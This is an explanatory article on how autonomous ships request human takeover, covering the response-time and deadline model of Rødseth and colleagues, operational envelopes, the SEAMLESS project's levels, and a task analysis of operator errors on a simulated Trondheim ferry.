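# Takeover requests and handover time between autonomous ships and remote operators

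## What happens when an autonomous ship asks for help

An autonomous ship's computers can keep it on its route and clear of other traffic, for all or part of a voyage, with nobody at the controls. In most designs, the software handles the situations its designers planned for, and a person, usually in an office ashore, handles the rest. When the software can't handle a situation, it can send that person an alert called a takeover request. The person must then work out what is happening and start steering a ship that may be many miles away.

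Fjørtoft and Rødseth argued in *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer* (2020) that sharing the work this way simplifies the automation, which no longer has to handle every situation, and that it might make autonomous ships more likely than autonomous cars. Sharing the work also creates a design problem, because the operator needs time to understand the situation before acting, and the time needed depends on the operator, the ship and the surrounding waters.

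### The people ashore

The office ashore is a remote operations centre. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, defines such a centre in its 2026 *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* as a location away from the ship from which people can operate some or all of the ship's functions. The qualified people who do so are remote operators.

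Developers of autonomous cargo ships hope that one shore crew can look after several vessels. *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* (Krogness, July 2026) describes how Norwegian developers expect this to work. While all goes well, the crew's screens show only the most critical information about each ship. If one ship runs into difficulty, the system alerts the crew and the screens switch to a full view of that ship. If several ships need help at once, another crew takes over responsibility for some of them.

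How fast help comes depends largely on what the operator was doing when the ship asked for it. The operator may be watching at the controls, or may be on call and busy elsewhere, or even asleep. Fjørtoft and Rødseth roughly estimate that an operator already overseeing the ship can respond in under 10 seconds, one who is in the centre but busy with another task in under two minutes, and one who has to come from elsewhere in under 10 minutes. They based these figures on experience with conventional shipping and offered them only as indications, so the figures are useful mainly as orders of magnitude. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, asked whether the operator needs "six seconds or six minutes" and answered that it depends on how complex the situation is and how far the operator has lost touch with it.

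The person on call can be on board instead of ashore. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues consider a ship with a small crew who need not watch it constantly but must come when the system calls them. Engine rooms already work this way on ships with unattended machinery spaces, where the duty engineer can rest in a cabin until an alarm sounds.

### A requested takeover, step by step

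The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) built milliAmpere2, an 8.4-metre ferry, to carry passengers across a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*, used a simulated version of it to study takeovers. The simulated ferry can deal with one boat on a collision course. It detects the boat at about 40 metres, slows to a stop and lets it pass. With two boats, stopping for the first leaves the ferry in the path of the second, and a person has to step in.

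A ship's designers list the conditions it may meet and decide in advance whether the automation or a person handles each one. This description is the ship's operational envelope. Under the envelope in this example, the operator handles the case of two boats.

A requested takeover begins when the automation detects that it has reached a limit of this kind and sends a request. In the NTNU simulator, the request was a yellow box among the notifications on the operator's main screen. For an operator who has been idle for a long time, Porathe suggests a warning chime followed by a large display with an icon for the type of encounter and the side from which the other ship is coming.

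The operator has to notice the request. This takes a moment for someone at the desk, but an operator on call may have to wake up and walk to the controls.

Next the operator has to gain what is usually called situation awareness. IMO defines it as perceiving the surroundings and the state of the ship's systems, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. In the ferry example, an operator who sees two boats has only perceived them. Comprehension means realising that the ferry has stopped for one boat and is now in the way of the other, and projection means judging how soon the other will arrive. A good display can shorten this process. Porathe's would show the weather and light where the ship is, the automation's interpretation of the encounter, the manoeuvre it recommends, and a countdown to when it will carry out that manoeuvre unless the operator objects. He concedes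 that such a display helps only if the automation has interpreted the situation correctly. A wrong interpretation may well be the reason for the request.

The operator then decides whether to take control and, if so, what to do with it. To take control, the operator switches the ship from autonomous to manual mode by pressing a button, which is on a control panel in the NTNU simulator and on top of the joystick in Porathe's sketch. The automation then only carries out the operator's commands, and the operator steers until the danger has passed.

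Operators do not always assess the situation before taking control. In Cheng and colleagues' list of tasks, the operator presses the button to take control before assessing collision risk and choosing a strategy. This order may sometimes be sensible, but it means that the moment of switching, which is easy to read from a computer log, can come before the operator understands much about the situation.

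### When no request comes

The automation may also fail to detect a problem. It then sends no request, and the operator has to notice the problem unaided and make an unrequested takeover. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, use "handover" when the automation detects the event and "takeover" when the operator does, while Cheng and colleagues use "takeover" for both.

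Without an alert, the operator must be looking at the right ship at the right time, see the danger, and recognise that the automation is not dealing with it. This last step can be hard because the automation may appear to be working. When the ferry slows down for the first boat, it is doing exactly what it should, and the problem is what the stop leads to. Cheng and colleagues point out that the error looks the same in both kinds of takeover, since the operator fails to take control in time, but has different causes. After a request, the operator may have misread the alarm or needed too long to make sense of it. With no request, the operator may have stopped paying attention, as people tend to do when they supervise a machine that nearly always works.

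An on-call operator can hardly take over without a request, because nobody is watching the ship to spot a failure that the automation has missed. The ship therefore relies completely on its automation to detect when it has reached its limits, or on somebody else, such as the crew of another vessel, to raise the alarm.

### Three measures, and when the clock starts

Takeover time is how long a person takes to assume control. The time budget is how long they have before it is too late to avoid harm. Cheng and colleagues call this budget "available time" and set it at 20 or 60 seconds in their experiment. The IMO asks that operators have "ample time" but gives no figure.

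An operator who takes control one second before a collision has acted within the time budget but can do nothing useful with the ship. Researchers therefore also assess takeover quality, which is how safe the situation is when control passes. Cheng and colleagues rated a takeover adequate if, when control switched, each of the two boats was further from the ferry than the combined length of the boat and the ferry. For 7-metre boats, that distance is 15.4 metres, which a boat at 5 knots covers in about six seconds. This standard is modest but reasonable for small craft in a canal.

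Researchers start and stop the clock at different moments when they measure takeover time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles on cars and found that researchers use the terms inconsistently, with some calling takeover time what others call takeover reaction time. Many count from the request to the start of manual driving, but some of them define that start as the first touch on the controls and others as the first deliberate steering or braking. Definitions vary even more in research on ships.

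| Work | Clock starts when | Clock stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, simulated ferry | the hazard appears (the second boat leaves its berth) | the operator switches to manual mode |
| Liang and colleagues, cars | the car issues the request | the driver first steers or brakes deliberately |
| Fjørtoft and Rødseth, ships in general | the automation warns that it needs help | the operator can give the correct response |
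| Wróbel and colleagues, masters of manned ships | someone calls the master to the bridge | the master is on the bridge and ready to decide |

The measured takeover time depends on which events start and end the measurement. Suppose that a hazard arises and the automation needs 8 seconds to recognise it and send a request. The operator switches to manual mode 12 seconds after the request and first moves the joystick 5 seconds after that. The takeover time for this same response is 20 seconds from the hazard to the switch, 12 seconds from the request to the switch, or 17 seconds from the request to the first steering. Timing from the request also cannot measure an unrequested takeover, so a study that compares takeovers with and without an alert has to start timing at the hazard, as the NTNU team did.

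The masters' takeover times include the journey to the controls, as do Fjørtoft and Rødseth's for an operator who is elsewhere. The ferry and car times leave it out. A master on a manned ship has to get to the bridge from wherever they happen to be, while a remote operator would probably be sitting close to the controls. Wróbel and colleagues note that some earlier studies suggest a safe takeover needs around 20 seconds or more, but that those studies assume the person is already in the control room. Published takeover times can therefore be compared only if the reader knows when the timing started and where the person was.

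Comparing time budgets also requires care because studies define them differently. In the NTNU experiment, the budget ran from the appearance of the hazard to the collision. In research on cars, it usually runs from the takeover request to the point where the automation reaches its limit. If a ship's automation is slow to recognise a hazard, a 60-second budget that starts when the hazard appears may give the operator much less than 60 seconds of warning.

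### How far a ship travels in the meantime

One knot is one nautical mile (1,852 metres) per hour. The ferry in the NTNU simulator moves at 3 knots, or about 1.5 metres per second. Wróbel and colleagues take 18 knots, or a little over 9 metres per second, as a representative speed for a container ship.

| Time | Ferry at 3 knots | Ship at 18 knots |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 15 m | 93 m |
| 20 seconds | 31 m | 185 m |
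| 2 minutes | 185 m | 1.1 km (0.6 nautical miles) |
| 3 minutes | 278 m | 1.7 km (0.9 nautical miles) |
| 10 minutes | 926 m | 5.6 km (3 nautical miles) |

The other vessel's movement matters too. Two ships meeting head-on at 18 knots each close a gap of 6 nautical miles in ten minutes, which is all the time Fjørtoft and Rødseth allow for an operator to arrive from elsewhere and regain safe control.

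Even so, ships often have more time than cars. In the studies that Liang and colleagues compared, researchers recommend time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds for cars. A car at 120 kilometres per hour covers 233 metres in 7 seconds, a time budget that researchers have often tested, while a ship at 18 knots needs 25 seconds to cover the same distance. Ships also have more room on open water, and radar can show another ship miles away, so an encounter may develop over many minutes. In a canal or harbour, ships lose much of this advantage, as the 20-second condition in the ferry experiment suggests.

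Ships also take more of the available time to respond. They have no brakes, so they slow down by cutting or reversing their propulsion, and a heavy ship travels a long way before it stops. When the rudder turns, the bow takes a while to swing, and meanwhile the hull keeps sliding close to its old track. A large ship therefore has to act well before a collision to avoid it. If a ship needs three minutes to turn clear and the automation detects the danger six minutes ahead, the operator has three minutes to take over, even if the situation looks calm on screen. As Porathe notes, the collision regulations also require evasive action to be "early and substantial", without saying how early.

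The automation can try to gain time by slowing down or stopping while the operator gets ready. Whether this is enough depends on the operator's maximum response time and the automation's response deadline, two quantities that Fjørtoft and Rødseth define. *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* (Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl, 2021) developed the idea into a formal model. However, stopping is not always safe. In the Trondheim example, stopping put the ferry in the way of the second boat.

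## How long the ship must manage alone: the formal model

An operator who needs ten minutes to reach the controls can safely oversee a ship only if the automation can keep it out of danger for more than ten minutes. Rødseth and colleagues, at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF Ocean, built a formal model that compares these two times. A designer can use it to decide whether the operator may leave the controls.

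### Two worst cases

The maximum response time, T_MR, is the longest time the operator will need to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. The response deadline, T_DL, is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the operation safe without help. Both values depend on the situation. In mid-ocean, with clear weather and no traffic, the automation may manage for hours, so the crew can sleep. When the ship enters a harbour, the deadline may shrink to seconds, so someone must already be at the controls.

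The safety condition follows from the definitions. If the automation sends a request at time zero, the operator will be ready no later than T_MR, and the ship will stay safe at least until T_DL. The operator is therefore sure to be ready in time if

T_DL > T_MR

Average times would not ensure that the operator takes over in time. If an operator usually responds in two minutes and the automation can usually manage alone for four, the handover still fails whenever a slow response coincides with an encounter that develops quickly.

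The time available for a handover changes as the ship moves, so the automation must keep recalculating it and send the request before it falls below T_MR. If an operator needs ten minutes, a request sent with eight minutes left is late, even if the ship is not yet in danger and the screen shows nothing wrong.

Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, call the condition necessary. It is not sufficient for safety, because an operator who is ready in time can still choose the wrong manoeuvre.

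### From programmable limits to a deadline

The model grew out of an older idea called constrained autonomy. *Characterization of autonomy in merchant ships* (Rødseth, Nordahl and Hoem, 2018) described a ship with programmable limits on what it may do alone, such as a maximum deviation from its planned speed or track. When the ship reaches a limit, the automation must alert the crew.

Rødseth developed this in *Defining Ship Autonomy by Characteristic Factors*, published in Lee and Rødseth's *Proceedings of the 1st International Conference on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2018). In this paper, designers set the limits so that the automation detects that it is approaching something it cannot handle while the operator still has time to respond. That version of the model had a single time limit, the operator command latency, which is how long the ship waits for the operator before it starts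 its own emergency procedure. Any situation that needs a person had to remain safe for longer than this latency.

In his 2018 paper, Rødseth gave two reasons for preferring such a system. One is that operators don't have to stay attentive for hours if the ship calls them only when necessary. Rødseth thought it reasonable to expect fewer lapses as a result, but added that neither he nor his team had studied the effect.

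The other reason for limiting the software is that nobody can test collision avoidance against every possible arrangement of ships. Machine learning makes testing harder still, because developers cannot say in advance where the trained software's abilities end. If designers restrict the software to, say, a certain number of ships at certain distances, testers have a bounded set of cases to cover and the operator handles the rest. Rødseth conceded that it was not yet clear how easily designers could find suitable limits.

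In 2020, Fjørtoft and Rødseth then split the single time limit into T_MR, which describes the people and their working arrangements, and T_DL, which describes the ship and its surroundings. A designer can improve either one, for example by moving the operator's bed closer to the bridge to shorten T_MR or by fitting a better radar to lengthen T_DL.

### Four degrees of automation and of human control

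Rødseth and colleagues used the two times to define two scales in 2021.

| Degree | Automation | Human control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low: it needs a person all the time (T_DL = 0) | None: nobody will come (T_MR is infinite) |
| 1 | Partial: it can manage for a while but cannot calculate how long (T_DL > 0) | Available: the operator must come from elsewhere, perhaps from bed (T_MR above about 20 minutes) |
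| 2 | Constrained: it can calculate a time for which it will manage (T_DL > t) | Discontinuous: the operator is awake but busy with something else (T_MR above about 1 minute) |
| 3 | Full: it can manage indefinitely (T_DL is infinite) | Continuous: the operator is at the controls (T_MR about 0) |

A ship's combination of automation level and operator availability can change during a voyage. On a calm night at sea, the ship might sail with constrained automation and an available operator. In port, it might use low automation with an operator continuously at the controls. Some combinations are impossible, such as low automation while everyone is asleep.

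The marks of 1 and 20 minutes are rough, as the authors say. In 2020, Fjørtoft and Rødseth allowed under 10 minutes for an on-call operator who might be asleep, but a year later the figure for sleeping crew was 20. For an operator in a remote operations centre, Rødseth and Wennersberg think that less than a minute is "very likely" to be enough. They base this partly on an experiment in which car drivers needed about seven seconds, though they acknowledge that people build up a picture of the situation differently on a ship or ashore than in a car. None of these figures comes from timing operators of autonomous ships, so a designer would have to replace them with measurements such as the response times that Wróbel and colleagues collected from ship masters.

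### Why partial automation keeps the operator close

Partial and constrained automation may steer equally well, but they differ in whether the system can work out how long it can keep steering.

Rødseth and Wennersberg explain this with an ordinary autopilot, which holds a course but does not avoid obstacles. On an empty sea, the officer can leave it alone, knowing there will be nothing to hit for some time. In waters with other ships, it needs constant supervision because it will steer straight at whatever is ahead. Connecting it to a radar that sounds a collision alarm early enough lets the officer leave it alone again. The autopilot does the same job in all three cases, but in the second only the officer can tell when to intervene.

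The operator of a partly automated ship always has to guess how long the automation will cope alone, and may not know which situations it handles badly. On a quiet fjord crossing in good weather, the operator may decide to leave the controls for several minutes, and will usually be right. But because this is still a guess, it is more prudent to stay close. Rødseth's 2018 paper concluded that partial automation would generally save no more crew than much simpler automatic systems do.

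The calculation of the deadline shows the same problem in formal terms. Fjørtoft and Rødseth describe an operation as a set of states with timed transitions between them. The ship might pass from clear water to a close encounter, then to a state that only a person can handle, and finally, if nobody responds, to an emergency procedure. Each route through the states takes a certain time, and the deadline is the duration of the quickest one:

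T_DL = the minimum, over all routes to the emergency procedure, of the sum of the transition times

If an approaching ship would force an emergency procedure after eight minutes and a failing sensor would do so after three, the deadline is three minutes. The authors expect most routes to have only two or three steps.

The sum no longer works when a route passes through a state in which the automation might not find a solution. Software searching for a safe path through traffic can be in such a state, because nobody knows beforehand whether the search will succeed. Fjørtoft and Rødseth suggest that designers either set a time limit on the search, after which the automation must call for help, or give the whole situation to the operator from the start. Once designers have done this for every uncertain state, each remaining state has a definite deadline and the automation is constrained.

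### How the operational envelope records the duties

The operational envelope extends carmaking's operational design domain, which lists the conditions in which a car can drive itself. Rødseth and colleagues added the human share of the work, because a ship's plan also includes the conditions in which a person takes over.

The envelope has two parts. The first is the set of all conditions in which the ship may operate, including traffic, wind, visibility and the state of its own sensors and engines. The second divides these conditions into regions for each function, such as navigation, energy production or cargo handling, and assigns each region to the automation, a person or both. Every condition must fall into exactly one region for each function, so that no situation is left without a controller and the automation and the operator cannot each believe that the other is in charge.

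Each function has its own deadline, and the ship's deadline is the earliest of these. Automatic navigation that can run unattended for another hour is of little use if the power supply needs a person within ten minutes.

Rødseth and colleagues tried the method on a return voyage between the Norwegian ports of Orkanger and Trondheim. They broke the voyage into 20 legs and port operations, reduced these to six general types of operation, and needed eight assignments to cover three functions. Navigation in port and in dense traffic became one operator-controlled task. Because the assignments refer to conditions rather than places, the owner could move the ship to another route and keep its approval, as long as conditions on the new route stayed within the envelope. The IMO's MASS Code also uses an operational envelope.

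The model represents the transfer as a simple diagram with four states. The controller is idle until the operator hands it the ship, and then it navigates automatically. When traffic becomes too dense, it sends a takeover request and enters a third state, in which it keeps steering while it waits for the operator. If the deadline expires before anyone takes over, it enters the fourth state, a fallback such as stopping and holding position.

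The automation must therefore keep controlling the ship after the takeover request, while conditions worsen, for as long as the operator needs to take over.

### An illustration: two ships meeting head-on

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the model works. An autonomous ship and another ship are heading straight at each other at 14 knots each, so the gap between them closes at 28 knots. The automation detects the other ship at 6 nautical miles and immediately determines that it needs help. A turn will avoid the other ship safely only if it starts at least 2 nautical miles away.

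The ships have 4 nautical miles to cover before that point. At 28 knots, the deadline is therefore 4 ÷ 28 hours, or about 8.6 minutes. An operator who needs 1 minute is ready with more than seven minutes to spare, when the ships are still about 5.5 nautical miles apart. Taking 20 minutes is far too long, because the ships would meet less than 13 minutes after detection.

Turning the calculation round gives the detection distance that each operator requires:

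detection distance = distance of the last safe manoeuvre + closing speed × T_MR

| Operator | T_MR | Detection distance required |
|---|---|---|
| In the centre, busy with another task | 1 minute | 2.5 nautical miles |
| On call, by Fjørtoft and Rødseth's estimate | 10 minutes | 6.7 nautical miles |
| Asleep, by Rødseth and colleagues' estimate | 20 minutes | 11.3 nautical miles |

The two estimates for an operator who may be asleep require quite different sensor ranges. A range of 6 nautical miles is nearly enough for the first but barely half of what the second requires. Rødseth and Wennersberg think that a 20-minute deadline may be feasible on the open sea in fair weather with a good long-range radar. A small wooden boat would be harder to detect in time if it gave a weak radar echo.

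The deadline also depends on the other assumptions. If the other ship makes 20 knots instead of 14, the deadline falls to about 7 minutes. If the automation must track the other ship for two minutes before it can determine that a takeover request is needed, 6.6 minutes remain. If the fallback needs more room than an ordinary turn, the automation must start it earlier, and having to start it at 3 nautical miles cuts the deadline to 6.4 minutes.

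### Can the automation know its own deadline?

The example assumes that the other ship holds its course and speed. Real ships turn to enter a port, to avoid a third vessel or because their officers have misread the situation, and any such turn can immediately change the deadline.

For example, an oncoming ship, again at 14 knots, may be on course to pass a mile to one side, and the automation calculates that it will not need the operator's help. If the oncoming ship then turns about 39 degrees towards the autonomous ship's track at a distance of 3 nautical miles, the two are on a collision course and will be 2 nautical miles apart in a little over two minutes. The operator now has about two minutes to take over, although the calculation had treated 20 minutes as safe.

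The automation could guard against this by assuming that any ship in sight may turn towards it at any time. Its deadline would then be reliable but very short whenever there was traffic, and the operator could seldom leave the controls. If it instead assumed that other ships will behave reasonably, the deadlines would be longer but would hold only if those ships did so, and T_DL would no longer be the guaranteed minimum that the safety condition requires.

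Rødseth and colleagues write that it is generally impossible to know what a person at the helm of another ship will do in a complex situation, and that acting on a prediction may be too risky even when the prediction is probably right. They therefore leave such situations to the operator, at least until ships exchange more information about their intentions or the traffic rules become easier for software to follow.

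This division of work is sensible, but it limits what the model can guarantee. The automation can calculate a dependable deadline where there are few ships and plenty of room. In a busy strait, the envelope would have to require that a person who is already paying attention navigates, so the time needed for a takeover would hardly matter. The hardest cases are in moderate traffic that can become dense within minutes. There the automation has to recognise that conditions are about to leave its region, which requires predicting what other ships will do.

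The papers also leave much of the calculation to the designer. Rødseth and colleagues include a function that gives the deadline for each task and condition, but they don't specify how to compute it. Fjørtoft and Rødseth's sum of transition times is more concrete, but the designer still has to supply the times. Engineers can measure them for a failing battery, but in an encounter with a fishing boat they will depend on what its skipper does next.

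### Why the authors trust a human backup on ships

Car manufacturers have mostly tried to build vehicles that need no human help. Rødseth and colleagues think that shipping should instead keep operators ashore who can help, since the cost of employing them is small compared with the price of a large ship and the damage it can do. They add that an operator usually has more time to respond than a driver, and that a ship may need human help because people on other ships are unpredictable.

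Rødseth (2022), in *Who will be first*, a set of lecture slides, put numbers to the comparison.

| | Car | Ship |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | €20,000 | €20 million |
| Typical speed | 100 km/h | 30 km/h |
| Obstacle detection range | 50 m | 6,000 m |
| "Crew reaction time" | 2 seconds | 12 minutes |

The figures in the last row seem to give the time until the vehicle reaches a stationary obstacle, because they match the two rows above. A ship at 30 kilometres per hour covers 6,000 metres in exactly 12 minutes, and a car at 100 kilometres per hour covers 50 metres in 1.8 seconds. These times would therefore be an upper limit on the time available, not a measure of how fast people react.

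Read this way, the slides support the general point, since the time available is minutes rather than seconds. But 12 minutes is generous, because it leaves no room for the ship to turn or stop, and an oncoming ship at the same speed would halve it. In the head-on example, a detection range of 6,000 metres (3.2 nautical miles) would leave a deadline of only 2.7 minutes, which is still enough for an attentive operator ashore but not for one who has to get out of bed.

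There is also some tension between Rødseth and Wennersberg's arguments. They want a person in reserve because other ships are unpredictable, but that unpredictability makes it hard to say how long the person can safely stay away. Their economic argument is stronger. They point out that once a company has operators ashore for other reasons, it gains little by spending heavily on software for rare and difficult situations. They add that somebody must act as captain anyway, that owners are unlikely to leave such a valuable asset unsupervised, and that a ship with a broken component needs people to repair or salvage it.

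### What is the maximum of a human response time?

The longest time an operator will need to take over is hard to determine. Most operators answer a call promptly, but a few are in the shower, have silenced the alarm by mistake, or sit down at the controls and look at the wrong ship. Response times therefore tend to have a long tail, and a response can always be slower than the designer allowed for.

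A second invented example shows how much the time allowed for a response depends on the percentile the designer chooses. Suppose that half of an operator's responses take less than 1 minute and 95 percent take less than 3, and that the times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses and no maximum. One response in a hundred then takes more than 4.7 minutes, one in a thousand more than 7.9, and one in ten thousand more than 12. The operator would miss the 8.6-minute deadline in the head-on example about once in 1,500 requests.

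In practice, the designer has to state how often the operator may exceed T_MR and set its value accordingly. Calling T_MR a maximum hides this choice. In the example, setting it at 3 minutes would make one response in twenty late.

A complicated encounter gives the ship less time and takes the operator longer to understand, so a T_MR measured in easy situations will be too short for hard ones. Rødseth and Wennersberg also assume that one operator handles at most six ships and that colleagues stand by for longer incidents. Without those colleagues, T_MR for one ship would have to include the time the operator might spend dealing with an incident on another.

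Fjørtoft and Rødseth use a fallback to protect against a late operator. If the deadline passes, the automation puts the ship into a prepared state. They cite a similar proposal for cars by Inagaki and Sheridan, who wanted it written explicitly into the rules that the vehicle will reduce the risk by itself if the driver fails to respond.

A designer can accept a modest percentage of late operators if the ship has a good fallback, because a slow response then causes delay and perhaps some embarrassment. With a poor fallback, the same percentage would mean accidents. Rødseth and colleagues do not claim that a fallback is safe. They chose the term "minimum risk condition" because a ship stopped at sea may still be in danger. Two years later, Rødseth and Wennersberg preferred "fallback" because the risk need only be tolerable and is generally not the minimum. Tests at sea are needed to show how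 well such manoeuvres work.

### The price of caution

Designers can meet almost any T_MR by having the ship call the operator earlier, but it will then call more often about encounters that would have resolved on their own.

In the head-on example, a ship with a sleeping operator has to consider traffic out to 11.3 nautical miles instead of 6. If ships are evenly spread, the larger circle will contain about three and a half times as many. Each ship also has more time to change course for unrelated reasons before it comes close, so more of the predicted problems will never occur. Operators who are repeatedly called to the controls unnecessarily may respond more slowly the next time, which would lengthen the T_MR that the early calls were meant to allow for.

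The German project B0 | BZERO has drafted such limits for a ship that still has its crew, with the aim of leaving the bridge without an officer on watch for eight hours. *Learning to Swim* (Ugé and Hochgeschurz, 2021) lists 15 preliminary factors that determine when the system must call an officer. One is having to give way to another vessel that will pass within 1.5 nautical miles in 12 minutes or less. Others include visibility of 3 nautical miles or less, wind of at least force 8 on the Beaufort scale and the failure of important equipment.

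At the closing speed in the head-on example, the ships would be 5.6 nautical miles apart 12 minutes before the closest approach. The officer would then have about 7.7 minutes, not 12, until the last safe turn. That is enough time for an officer who is awake somewhere on board, but not for one who needs 20 minutes.

The project tries to make frequent calls bearable. For some limits, such as strong wind, the officer must take over at once. For others, including close encounters, the officer first evaluates the situation and may pick a manoeuvre that the system proposes, which leaves the system in control. The master can also adjust many of the limits to suit the ship, since a roll angle that is safe for one ship may be alarming on another. However, a master who is tired of being called can loosen the limits and so shorten the warning, perhaps without intending to.

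Rødseth and his co-authors treat calls for help mainly as a way to save money, because an operator who is there anyway can handle rare cases more cheaply than software can. The saving depends on those cases being rare, but their papers don't estimate how many requests a ship would send in a day. Without that estimate, a company cannot tell whether an operator can look after six ships or only one.

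### Autonomy as something present or absent

The scale Rødseth proposed in 2018 had five degrees of automation, and the 2021 model has four. In *Levels of autonomy for ships* (2022), Rødseth and colleagues kept the distinction between full and constrained autonomy and considered the constrained kind more relevant to ships today. In 2023, Rødseth and Wennersberg gave up the idea of a scale. They treat autonomy as either present or absent, depending on whether operators can trust the automation to do its job without attention and call them in time, or must keep an eye on it.

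They replaced the levels with nested domains. In the innermost, which they call the constrained autonomy domain, the automation is in charge and T_DL exceeds T_MR. In the next, the automation can still steer but cannot guarantee enough warning, so a person is in charge and must pay attention. Further out, but still within the operational envelope, the person has to do the work. Outside the envelope, only the fallback is available.

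In a car, the system may drive until it reaches the limit of what it can do, and the driver is then needed immediately. A ship with constrained autonomy must request a takeover earlier, at least the operator's response time before it reaches that limit. This margin allows a proper handover but reduces the range in which the ship can operate autonomously.

The binary view is clearer than a label such as "level 3" because operators can tell from "present" or "absent" whether they may leave the room. It can be mistaken for a description of the ship alone, but whether T_DL exceeds T_MR also depends on the operator. A ship with a five-minute deadline is autonomous if its operator is at the next desk but not if the operator is asleep down the corridor. Rødseth and Wennersberg accept this when they argue that moving the crew ashore changes only T_MR, not the definition of autonomy.

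The outer zones have their own risks. Park and Kim (2025), in *STPA analysis for safe operation of maritime autonomous surface ship*, looked for hazards in ships that have left the conditions their automation was designed for but are still within the wider conditions in which they may operate. A person should be in control of the ship at that point, and the ship is most vulnerable if that person does not know they should be.

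### How SEAMLESS applies the scheme

SEAMLESS, a European project that began in 2023, is developing autonomous ships for short sea routes and inland waterways. Braga and Fjørtoft (2025), in *MASS operations in port calls*, describe its four levels:

- L1, direct control: the operator has full control, with fairly simple automation to help.
- L2, automatic operations: the automation does the work, for example docking, under continuous supervision.
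- L3, constrained autonomous: the automation works without continuous supervision.
- L4, autonomous: the definition refers back to constrained autonomy.

The step from L2 to L3 matters most for handover, because at L3 the operator may stop watching. L4 adds little, which fits Rødseth and Wennersberg's doubts about ships that never need human help.

Braga and Fjørtoft combine these levels with four operational states. The ship normally sails in the first state, at L3 or L4. A first warning moves it to the second, in which it requests assistance from the remote operations centre. If conditions get worse, it moves to the third and requests direct control. The fourth state is the fallback, used when the deadline has passed or the centre cannot take control. Unlike the single request in the 2021 diagram, this sequence gives the operator some notice before direct control is needed.

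The paper illustrates the states with sample limits. In the first state, the wind is below 10 knots (only a gentle breeze), visibility exceeds 3 nautical miles, T_MR is under 20 seconds and T_DL is under 30 seconds. A T_MR of 20 seconds assumes an operator who is more or less watching already, which seems inconsistent with a level defined by the absence of continuous supervision.

The sample limits also fail to enforce the model's safety condition, because they set a maximum for the deadline when the condition requires a minimum. A ship with a T_MR of 18 seconds and a T_DL of 10 seconds would satisfy both limits, but its operator would be 8 seconds late. The wind limit drops to 8 knots for the second state, which should represent worse conditions, so a ship in a 12-knot wind fits neither state. The numbers can illustrate the format, but an engineer could not build a request system from them.

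Braga and Fjørtoft expect a ship to spend long periods between ports in the first state. They consider arrival and departure harder, because the ship is in confined water among other vessels, tugs and pilots, and the operator must respond as quickly as possible. They say cargo handling also needs the quickest possible response, because people on the quay can be injured if the operator is slow. A single T_MR for a whole voyage would therefore be either needlessly strict at sea or too lax in port.

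Switching between autonomy levels can itself be dangerous. *System Theoretic Process Analysis Based Safety On Different Autonomy Levels* (Sumon, Rokseth and colleagues, 2024) examines a SEAMLESS ship as it unmoors, leaves the berth and departs from port. It looks for commands that would be unsafe in each control mode and for hazards that arise when the ship switches modes. The formal model has no term for these hazards because it assumes the problem is solved once the operator is ready. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, reports that SEAMLESS is also developing a risk-based approval process.

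The project has not yet shown that the scheme works on the water. *SEAMLESS*, an article in the Port of Barcelona's online magazine PierNext, reports that the project had not achieved all its objectives and expected to do so in pilots planned for 2026 in real conditions.

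## What the operator must do before acting, and how a request can be staged

The formal model treats the operator's response as a single interval, T_MR, which ends when the operator is ready to act. Safety researchers have examined that interval in more detail by breaking the takeover into tasks and asking how each could go wrong. Others have studied what the ship should announce in its request, how early it should do so, and what the operator needs to know before taking control.

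### How the method works

*Human-system concurrent task analysis for maritime autonomous surface ship operation and safety* (2019) introduced a method called Human-System Interaction in Autonomy (H-SIA) for ships on a collision course. According to *A generic approach to analysing failures in human – System interaction in autonomy*, conventional safety methods often examine only the people, the software or the equipment. H-SIA covers all three together because a failure in one can spread to another. For example, if the ship does not detect a boat, it sends no alarm, and the operator has nothing to respond to.

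The analyst first draws an event sequence diagram. This is a flowchart that starts with an initiating event, such as a boat on a collision course, and branches at each later event that could change the outcome. A set of questions about the ship's design helps the analyst decide which events to include. Many events either succeed or fail, but some have a third outcome, such as a takeover, which can be adequate, inadequate or a failure.

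The second part is the concurrent task analysis, which Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023) explain in detail in *New Design Solutions and Procedures for Ensuring Meaningful Human Control*. The analyst starts from a common goal, such as avoiding the collision, and lists the tasks separately for each person and each automated system. The events in the diagram become high-level tasks, which the analyst divides into smaller ones. Some of these, such as watching the screens, are continuous, while others start only when an earlier task triggers them. The analyst also marks every task that receives something from another person or system, or provides something to one, because a failure can spread at these points.

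Under the method's rules, an analyst stops dividing a task once it consists only of gathering information, making a decision or taking an action, and its links to other people's or systems' tasks are clear. These three phases come from a model of operators in nuclear power plants, and H-SIA applies them to software as well.

### One collision case, task by task

Cheng and colleagues applied the method to the simulated Trondheim ferry. Their diagram begins with one or two boats on a collision course. Two boats are the operator's responsibility, and that path splits according to whether the ferry sends an alarm. On both branches, the operator must then take control and steer clear.

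The task analysis gives the operator seven basic tasks, each with a matching error.

| The operator must | Link with the ferry | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| keep watching the screens | the ferry must send the data | does not check them regularly |
| detect boats on a collision course | | misses the danger or sees it late |
| notice the alarm | the ferry must send it | misses it or notices it late |
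| press the button to take control | the ferry changes mode | presses it late or not at all |
| assess the collision risk | | misjudges it or takes too long |
| choose a strategy | | has no suitable plan |
| steer with the joystick | the ferry carries out the commands | steers badly |

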